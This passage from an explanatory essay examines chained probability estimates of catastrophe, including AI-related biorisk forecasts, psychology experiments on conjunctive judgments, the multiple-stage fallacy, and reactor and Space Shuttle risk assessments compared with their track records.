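None of the three ranges contains $100,000, so an analyst who used only one method would think the decision was clear despite her uncertainty. But the survey supports the spending and the other two methods don't. Without discounting, the cost is at most $1,600 under any method, so all three support the spending.

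The methods don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different things. The accident model includes one type of research, and the power laws assume that future violence will resemble past violence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that both leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes biological weapons much easier to develop. People answering the survey could take this into account, but nobody knows how they did so or how representative they were. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, both specialists and superforecasters considered biological risks less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear weapons, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

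### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that even the lower estimates lack credible support. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he notes that the Gryphon Scientific report doesn't mention existential risk and that its largest modelled death toll is 80 million. The report therefore doesn't support the last step of the accident model, from a pandemic to extinction.

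Thorstad mainly criticises the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30, about 400 times the top of the accident model's range. Thorstad argues that most experts are sceptical of such figures and that Ord mostly lists facts the sceptics already accept. A reader replied that biology done outside professional laboratories could be much more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. This is a reason why estimates based on past records might be too low, but it doesn't support 1 in 30 over 1 in 3,000.

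In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad also criticises calculations of the value of preventing extinction, partly for ignoring background risk, meaning the risk of extinction that remains even if a particular threat is dealt with. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years. But if the survey's 2% risk per century continued indefinitely, humanity would last only about 5,000 years on average, and preventing extinction now would save about 320 times fewer years of life.

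The value of preventing extinction therefore falls as the probability of extinction rises. Multiplying the highest risk by the longest future overstates the benefit, unless the risk later falls. An even chance that the risk soon falls close to zero would restore about half of the 1.6 million years.

### How AI changes the estimates

Two studies from 2025 estimate how AI would change the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic. In one of them, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to a memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist gave a baseline of 0.3%, and 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability,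 such as matching a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. According to Longterm Wiki, the study estimated that safeguards could bring the risk almost back to the baseline.

The fivefold increase may not be due to that one ability alone. If AI can pass the test, it is probably also better at many other things, and forecasters should account for this when they imagine the condition. The 1.5% therefore doesn't measure how much the risk would fall if a company removed only the tested ability from its models.

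The other study, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (GovAI, 2025), breaks the risk of attacks by individuals or very small groups into steps. Its model multiplies the number of people in three groups by the share who have the technical ability, the chance that nobody stops them, the share who would try, and a 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. In the scenario with AI, the share of science graduates with the technical ability rises by 10 percentage points, and AI can also help people plan.

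| Group | People | Technically able: now, and with AI | Would try each year, per million able people: now, and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 |

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the study and gave their own estimates.

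| Annual probability of an epidemic | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, median and 90% range | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers, median answers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The agreement between these figures and the survey's is weaker evidence than it seems, because Righetti co-wrote both studies and used the survey's results as an input, and the reviewers read the model before they answered. The survey also covers a different event, which includes attacks by governments and accidents but requires ten times as many deaths.

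Righetti's two results depend on the same unknowns, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic. These largely cancel out when the results are compared, as the base rate did for the nuclear safeguards, so the roughly sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either probability. The overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might well lower the risk.

The expected deaths depend on whether the median or the mean is used. Righetti reports 2,000 deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI, and values the difference at about $100 billion a year, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. These figures are medians of very skewed distributions. If the distributions are roughly lognormal, the means are about four times as high, around 8,000 and more than 50,000. Using the means would put the AI scenario well above the threshold, which it only just reaches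 with the medians.

### Skill, effort and intent

Righetti's steps depend on each other in several ways, most of which make the risk higher than the product of the steps' average probabilities. A person who keeps trying after failures is more likely to succeed at both the technical and the practical stages, just as international tension raised several probabilities at once in the nuclear example.

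Ability and intent are also related in Righetti's estimates. Among people with the ability, biology PhDs would try at 30 times the rate of the last group, so using one average rate for everyone would underestimate the risk. AI could strengthen this link by encouraging people who would otherwise expect to fail. Righetti doubles the attempt rates of the two less skilled groups in the AI scenario, and an analyst who changed only their ability would calculate only half of their contribution to the risk.

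Some dependence could work in the other direction. Persistence might raise the chance of technical success but lower the chance of avoiding arrest, because long preparation gives the police more time to notice. Governments might also respond to more capable AI by tightening controls. Multiplying the new chance of technical success by the old chance of not being stopped would then overestimate the risk.

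The specialists Righetti interviewed mostly described several imperfect layers of defence rather than a single hard step that blocks every attempt. Removing more than one layer multiplies the risk. If AI doubled the chance of success at each of two stages, the risk would quadruple, but separate tests of each ability would show only a doubling. In Righetti's model, adding a third AI ability raises the expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

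Experiments can test the technical step directly. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* describes a randomised trial in which people attempted a set of laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. Of those with the model, 5.2% completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those with the model did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

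The trial provides no evidence of the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario. If AI left technical ability unchanged, most of the modelled increase in risk would disappear, however well language models scored on written tests. But the result applies only to the language models in the trial, and newer ones may be better at teaching. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would give better evidence about this step than another survey.

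## Experiments on how people estimate the steps of a chain

In published estimates of nuclear war and pandemics, the probabilities of most later steps come from judgment. Psychologists have studied such judgments since at least the 1970s, often using marbles and spinners because the right answer can be calculated. People tend to guess too high when they estimate the probability of a whole chain, but when they choose a number for each step, the product can be too low.

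### Guessing the whole chain at once

In an experiment reported in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), people chose between bets on drawing red marbles from a bag. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three of the bets.

| Bet | Red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red in a single draw | 50% | 50% |
| Red seven times in a row | 90% | 48% |
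| Red at least once in seven draws | 10% | 52% |

Most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to "at least once", so they chose the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance of success on each draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough.

The three bets are almost equally good, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, measured it by showing 210 people sets of three independent events and asking for the probability that all three would happen. Most people saw the events as spinners with a black sector, and the rest saw percentages. Three events can't all happen more often than the least likely of them does, but only 22% of the participants gave estimates consistent with this rule in all 12 sets.

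| Correct probability | Mean answer, everyone | People who rarely broke the rule | People who nearly always broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.077 | 0.015 | 0.194 |
| 0.016 | 0.135 | 0.039 | 0.303 |
| 0.125 | 0.322 | 0.149 | 0.528 |

Even among the people who rarely broke the rule, the mean estimate for the rarest combination was more than seven times too high. A few very high answers can pull up a mean, so the typical error may have been smaller.

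Fischhoff then gave 115 people a short risk chain with the same probabilities, in which chemicals leak from a landfill, reach someone and make that person ill. The mean answer for the 0.002 case was again 0.077. Answers were almost the same whether the person at risk was the participant or somebody else.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, think that many people average the probabilities instead of multiplying them, giving most of the weight to the smaller one. With a weight of 0.8 on the smaller, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 combine to 0.56 instead of the correct 0.40. This rule fitted most of their participants better than multiplication did.

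In the first experiment, with 29 students, more practice with the separate events helped the students rank the combinations by likelihood, but they still overestimated the combinations' probabilities by about 17 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 41 students, those who could see their own estimates for the separate events overestimated by 8 points on average, compared with 20 for those who relied on memory. Multiplying the numbers on paper would remove this error, which is a good reason to write a risk chain down.

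### Choosing steps to fit a total

Fischhoff also reversed the task, giving participants three blank spinners and asking them to colour in black sectors so that all three arrows would land on black 25% of the time. On average they coloured about 38% of each spinner, and the product of the three averages is 5.6%. With equal sectors, they needed to colour 63% of each spinner to reach 25%. When the target was 0.2%, they coloured about 3% of each spinner, which gives a product roughly 70 times too small.

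This is the same misunderstanding as before, but here it makes the product too low. Suppose an analyst already believes a catastrophe has a 25% probability, and picks values for three steps that feel consistent with that belief. If she errs as these participants did, she will calculate about 6%. She should compare the product with her direct estimate and find out why they differ before she publishes either.

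### Branches that nobody lists

People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Fischhoff's participants estimated the chance that each of 12 spinners would land on black, and their answers implied a 99.6% chance that at least one would. When asked for that chance directly, they gave 67% on average.

Those participants could see every route. In *Fault Trees*, a 2012 reprint of their 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested what happens when some routes are missing. Experienced mechanics divided 100 imaginary failures among the branches of a diagram showing why a car might fail to start. The diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Another group of mechanics did the same with three of the named branches removed. They should have assigned all the failures from the missing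 branches to "all other problems", but that branch grew by only half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. So specialist knowledge helps, but specialists can't safely assume they would notice a gap in the list.

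The mechanics had to divide 100 failures among the branches, so any they didn't put under "other" went to another branch. An analyst who adds up the probabilities of several routes to catastrophe, however, has no fixed total, so forgetting a route lowers her estimate. The experiment compares one group's answers with another's, so it doesn't establish that the full diagram produced the right shares. A longer list could make people give too much weight to unlikely causes.

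### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Researchers have mostly tested decomposition, the splitting of a question into parts, on quantities that people can look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer either a whole problem or its parts. They found that decomposition helped most when people knew little about the answer.

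In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reported a more mixed result from an experiment with 280 people and ten problems. The table shows the typical factor by which answers to six of the problems were too high or too low.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Calculated from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US each year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
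| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition made estimates more accurate for five of the six problems whose answers ran into the millions, and less accurate for three of the four whose answers were small. For the large quantities, dividing one error factor by the other gives a median gain of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median gain as about 20-fold because they subtracted one error factor from the other.

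The immigration problem went badly because people were as unsure about the parts as about the whole, and their errors weren't independent. Many risk chains have the same weaknesses. Judging whether a government would ignore a warning is no easier than judging whether a war will happen, and an analyst who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the next.

Fewer experiments have tested decomposition on probabilities. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by way of a related event. For a related event B, the calculation has the form

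P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

The calculated answers were more accurate and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. This formula is kinder to errors than a risk chain is, because it averages the two conditional estimates and their random errors partly cancel. It also includes the route to A that doesn't pass through B. The advantage isn't universal, either. When untrained forecasters judged compound events, probabilities calculated from their separate estimates were no better calibrated than their direct answers. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.)

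The blog post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* describes the evidence for and against multiplying probabilities as weak. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with direct ones. Several of the successes in that review came from splitting a time series into parts such as trend and season, which has little in common with multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a war scenario.

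### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of long chains say that people list many steps, fail to condition properly on the earlier ones, leave out alternative routes, and so reach an estimate that is too low. They call this the multiple-stage fallacy. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* names Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, as one of three authors who argue this. It lists Nate Silver and Joseph Carlsmith among the people who have multiplied steps. Carlsmith's chain for AI catastrophe is now a standard example in the dispute.

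The most interesting complaint is about conditioning. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of a view in which each of four steps has a 30% chance, and gives the other 20% to a rival view in which each has a 90% chance. Her probability for any one step on its own is 42%. But each step that happens is evidence for the rival view, so it should raise her probability for the remaining steps.

| Step | Probability before any step has happened | Probability given the earlier steps |
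|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 42% | 56% |
| 3 | 42% | 72% |
| 4 | 42% | 82% |
| **Product** | 3.1% | 13.8% |

The chain rule requires the conditional probabilities in the right-hand column. To estimate the one for step 4, the analyst has to imagine that she was wrong about the first three steps and no longer trusts her original view. Yudkowsky argues that people don't realise how much such surprises should change their views. This judgement is especially hard when the analyst knows that other people hold a rival view but doesn't understand it well enough to reason from it.

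Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, 13 of the 15 correlations between answers for pairs of his six steps are positive, so a reviewer who was pessimistic about one step was usually pessimistic about others. A critic might cite this pattern too, but it is weak evidence because there were only about ten reviewers. It also doesn't show that anyone conditioned badly, since people with different outlooks would give correlated answers even if each followed the chain rule perfectly.

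Defenders of long chains can reply that the chain rule is exact, so the remedy for bad conditioning is to estimate the conditional probabilities better. They can add that a direct guess could be worse, as it was for Fischhoff's participants with their spinners, and that a written chain lets a reader see which step to dispute.

Defenders can also say that the missing routes sometimes add little probability, as Carlsmith judged. The fault-tree experiment is a reason to distrust that judgment, but it can't provide a better estimate.

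Examples such as Silver's 2% for Trump's nomination are a biased sample, because people seldom go back to a low forecast unless the event happens. A fair test would need a large set of chains collected before the outcomes were known.

The experiments are compatible with both sides. An unaided guess at the probability of a whole chain can be too high while a product of badly chosen step probabilities is too low, and the truth may be somewhere between them. But experiments with spinners can't test the complaint about conditioning, because the result of one spinner doesn't change the probabilities for the next. The experimenter also supplies a complete list of steps, which an analyst of an unprecedented event doesn't have.

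Tests with more realistic material still have some of these limits. In another of Fischhoff's tests, 43 people made up their own events in politics, weather and other fields, and in 42% of their answers they still rated the combination as more likely than its least likely part. This suggests the error isn't limited to spinners, but the events were deliberately unrelated to each other.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, some decomposed and some not, in under six hours. The results could give a first indication for ordinary questions but would be nearly useless for rare events, because if 70 events are each forecast at 1%, fewer than one should happen on average.

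### Intervals that are too narrow

Giving a range for each step protects against these errors only if the ranges are wide enough. Tversky and Kahneman report that in most studies, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that people had meant to contain 98% of them. Experts made the same mistake, and rewarding accuracy didn't remove it. If each of four ranges has a 30% chance of missing the true value, and the misses are independent, the chance that all four ranges contain their true values is 24%.

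If the right value for one step falls outside its interval, the product may still fall inside its own. In the invented chain, if the right value for step 4 is 0.6, above its upper end of 0.5, and the other steps are at their midpoints, the product is 0.043, well inside [0.0003, 0.135]. But the bounds are no longer guaranteed, and they fail more easily if the errors all go the same way. Dividing each step's lower end by 1.1 and multiplying its upper end by 1.1 widens the product's interval to about [0.0002, 0.198] and raises the endpoint ratio from 450 to about 965.

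An analyst can get a better range by changing how they ask for it. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, the group named a value that the true one should lie beyond only 10% of the time, but it did so 24% of the time. A different group saw the first group's median values and judged the chance that the true value lay beyond each one. They gave 34% on average for events that happened 26% of the time, so they were slightly too cautious. An analyst could therefore ask an expert how likely it is that the probability of step 4 exceeds 0.5, instead of asking for the upper end of a range. Nobody can check the answer in the same way, because no reference work lists the right probability for a step in an unprecedented catastrophe.

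Careful estimates of the four steps can't make up for a missing route. Suppose the invented chain leaves out another path to the same catastrophe, with a probability in [0.02, 0.1]. The total probability is then at least 0.02 and at most 0.235, the sum of the two upper bounds, which it can reach if the two routes can't both happen. The original upper bound of 0.135 was too low, and more research on the four steps would only have made the analyst more confident in it.

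The omission also affects her decision about the earlier safeguard, which is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.01. The original range included values on both sides of 0.01, but the new one lies entirely above it, so she should buy the safeguard if it works against both routes.

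## How reactor and spaceflight risk estimates compared with the record

Reactor meltdowns and spacecraft losses are rare, but some have happened since engineers estimated their probabilities decades ago from chains of uncertain failures. Those estimates can therefore be compared with the record, which is impossible for estimates of human extinction.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) says that around 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, but lacked the data and methods to show it. The commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen proposed calculating and adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. The result was the NRC's *Reactor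 Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

The study used event trees to list the possible accidents. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. The study estimated the probabilities of the branches with fault trees, like the one in the false-alarm model of nuclear war. One route to a meltdown had three steps.

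| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.2 per year |
| The backup cooling pumps then fail | 0.00015 |
| Grid power is still off after about an hour | 0.2 |
| **Product** | 6 in a million per year |

The second probability is correctly conditioned on the loss of the grid. The backup pumps fail only 0.00004 of the time when the grid is working, but they fail more often without it because some of them then depend on diesel generators, including one that two reactors share. Using 0.00004 would have made the product too low by a factor of almost four.

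The study gave nearly every failure rate a lognormal distribution and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. Its median estimate of the probability of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, or a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. Some readers mistook the median for the mean. If the range is the 90% range of a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 1 in 12,000.

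### The Lewis committee

In 1977 the NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method and recommended using it more widely. They couldn't tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were certain that the error margin, a factor of five, was too small, but they didn't offer a better number.

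Lewis and colleagues gave the example of three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the core to stop the reaction. Each rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If failures are independent, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures disable all three, the figure is one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two numbers and got one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The two models' results also differed by a factor of a million, which was not visible in the single figure, and the study did not carry that uncertainty through to its final range.

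The study treated earthquakes in a similar way. If an earthquake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling each of two safety systems, the chance that it disables both is one in a million under independence and 1 in 1,000 under complete dependence. The study chose 3 in 100,000, with an uncertainty factor of 30. This time it reported the width of the interval, but it concluded that earthquakes contribute very little to the total risk. The committee was not convinced by this or by similar conclusions about fires and accidents that people start.

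Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to a single number when data are scarce and models disagree this much, provided that the bounds are narrow enough to be useful and later stages of the calculation use them.

They also objected that the study had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that cut its calculated probability of one type of meltdown by a factor of ten, and many of the 98 lacked this feature.

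In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the nuclear industry's reviewers partly agreed. They judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13, but thought the study's mean was probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low. In a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the NRC said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

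### What fifteen years of work changed

In March 1979, six months after the committee reported, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The 1975 study had ranked small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, and the committee had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. The accident revived interest in the study's methods.

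The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) assessed five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, the two assessed in 1975. The upper end of each of its 90% ranges is about 10 to 100 times the lower end. That ratio was 25 for the 1975 range, so not all the newer ranges are wider.

The medians for both original plants fell, although the old and new ranges overlap considerably. *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the NRC report that makes the comparison, attributes the drop to changes in the plants as well as in the analysis. At Surry, for example, the two reactors can now share pumps and water tanks.

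One change in the analysis, directly relevant to the committee's complaint, was the addition of leaks from failed seals on the main coolant pumps, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. Analysts had not known about these failures when the 1975 study was done. The study had put the uncertainty about meltdowns from small leaks at a factor of about three, mostly because of uncertainty about how often the leaks would occur. That range covered only the leaks the study's analysts knew of, and the new frequency fell well outside it.

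The most important route to a meltdown also changed. In 1975 it was a leak at Surry and a failure to shut down the reactor or remove its heat at Peach Bottom. By 1990 it was a loss of all alternating-current power at both plants.

The NRC advises caution about any calculated frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year, because the analysis may have left events out. The median estimate for the Grand Gulf plant was about 1 in 1,000,000 per year, but the top of its 90% range was above 1 in 100,000 even without counting any omitted events.

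### Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the 1975 estimate with the world's record, though the comparison depends on what one counts. The paper counts three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

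| Count | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 median |
|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Melted reactors, with three at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| The first two accidents, in 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Without Chernobyl, which had a very different design | about 1 in 7,500 | 3 |

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the risk in 1975 was four to ten times the study's estimate. The upper figure is less convincing than the lower one because it comes from a period chosen to contain two accidents and few of the quiet years that followed.

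Three accidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Assuming a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. If the study's median had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. A rate of 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, would have produced nearly four accidents on average. The record therefore suggests that the median was too low, but it is compatible with the range that the committee called too narrow. The comparison is rough because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors and plants everywhere changed after each accident.

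The causes of the accidents are better evidence for the committee's view than the number of accidents is. Benjamin and colleagues say that Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because the control room's instruments were inadequate, a problem the 1975 study hadn't considered. They also say that the operators' errors at Chernobyl were beyond the scope of existing analyses. They class only Fukushima as a known risk, and counting it alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the 1975 study's figure.

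That classification is generous to the study. A tsunami caused the Fukushima accident, and the NRC had considered tidal waves in 1975 and dismissed their risk as negligible. The study covered American sites, so this wasn't strictly a failed prediction. But analysts can list a route to an accident and still assign it far too low a probability, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call such a risk known.

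### The Space Shuttle

NASA largely stopped calculating overall probabilities after an analysis for the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%. As a result, NASA's managers and engineers had very different ideas of the risk in the Shuttle's early years. The first two figures in the table come from a 2011 press report carried by collectSPACE, and most of the others come from Benjamin and colleagues.

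| Source | Chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, early 1980s | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, early 1980s | 1 in 100 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Limited assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Later full assessments | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| NASA in hindsight, for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Actual losses | 2 in 135 (1 in 68) |

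The two losses were Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The New York Times (2005) reported two losses in 113 flights, and the remaining 22 flights returned safely. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers' estimate.

The hindsight estimate comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression*, in which NASA applied what it had learned over 30 years to the Shuttle as it was at each launch. The press report gives slightly different numbers, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was the Challenger disaster. If these figures are right, the chance of completing the 24 flights before it without a loss was only 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or the figures may be too high because people who know how two Shuttles were lost overrate how likely those losses were.

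Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much of the early risk nobody could have calculated at the time, by removing from the hindsight model what NASA had learned from the two disasters. Just before the Challenger flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment could have found. If the full risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50. The managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000. Surprises accounted for a factor of five, and NASA could have discovered the remaining factor of 2,000 by analysing failures it already knew about.

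The risk didn't fall steadily, either. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, more debris hit the Shuttle during launch, which raised the total risk in the hindsight model by about 80%. A piece of foam later made the hole in Columbia's wing that led to the loss of the Shuttle.

Uncrewed rockets allow a broader comparison because they fail more often. For the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the total risk at first was about ten times the risk from known causes. It was about three times as high for the American Atlas and about equal for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. Benjamin and colleagues suggest multiplying the calculated risk of a new system by about two if its developers are under little pressure and use familiar technology, by five if they are rushed and use new technology, and by up to ten in extreme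 cases.

In these programmes the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault after it caused a failure. Nobody can use this method to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg generalised the problem in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*. A calculated probability is what the risk would be if the analysis were right. The total risk also includes the chance that the analysis is wrong:

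P(catastrophe) = P(right) × P(catastrophe | right) + P(wrong) × P(catastrophe | wrong)

Suppose a chain gives a probability of one in a billion. There is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and in that case the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is then

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Adding another safeguard to the chain, so that it gives one in a trillion, would leave the total almost unchanged. The same reasoning applied to Fouchier's estimate for influenza research, where a small chance that the critics were right outweighed the whole calculation.

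An error can also make a risk look too high, but this hardly matters when the calculated risk is tiny. A calculated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, because the true probability can't be below zero.

The second term acts as a floor under very small lower bounds. The chain with six transitions, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, had a lower bound of one in a million and an endpoint ratio of more than half a million. Adding the same 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk raises the lower bound to about 11 in a million and cuts the ratio to about 48,000. In the invented four-step chain, the lower bound rises only from 0.0003 to 0.000307, because it was already well above the floor.

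However, this narrowing depends on exact numbers for the second term. Suppose the analyst of the one-in-a-billion chain can say only that the chance of a serious error is between 0.1% and 10%, and that the risk in that case is between one in a million and one in a hundred. The total is then between 2 in a billion and 1 in 1,000. If she can't rule out that the risk is zero even when the analysis is wrong, the second term adds nothing to the lower bound and raises only the upper one.

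### Where the second pair of numbers could come from

Analysts can estimate the chance of error from the record of similar work. Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract scientific papers, though many flawed papers are never retracted. Reassessments like the one in 1990 are more relevant, since they show how often a second team finds an important route that the first team missed. Some errors are mistakes of method, such as ignoring the state-of-knowledge correlation between identical valves. Others are missing branches, which even experienced mechanics tended not to notice in the fault-tree experiment.

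The risk if the analysis is wrong is harder to estimate. An analyst could use the accident rate of comparable systems, or repeat the calculation without the safeguard she trusts least. She has to estimate this risk together with the chance of error, because both depend on what counts as an error. Errors of a factor of two are common but add little risk, while a complete failure of the theory is rare but may carry a high risk. Combining the chance of a minor error with the risk from a major one would overstate the total.

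A safety record can partly answer the objection that this argument makes anything look dangerous. Someone could, for example, assign a 1% chance of error and a one-in-a-thousand risk to a new kind of toaster, which together give a risk of 1 in 100,000. If 300,000 comparable activities have gone ahead without a catastrophe, their average risk is unlikely to exceed that figure. An experiment with no close precedent has no such record, so the one-in-a-thousand estimate needs its own justification.

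The rocket data suggest multiplying the estimate instead, which gives a very different answer for tiny probabilities. Multiplying one in a billion even by ten gives one in 100 million, 1,000 times less than the total from adding a term for error. Benjamin and colleagues defend multiplication by arguing that many repairs reduce known and unknown risks together. Redesigning a control room, for instance, also helps operators in accidents nobody has foreseen. But their evidence comes from systems that failed between once in two launches and once in several thousand reactor-years, so it can't show that unknown risks keep shrinking in proportion to known ones when the calculated probability is one in a billion. The NRC's warning about frequencies below 1 in 100,000 is a reason to doubt that they do.
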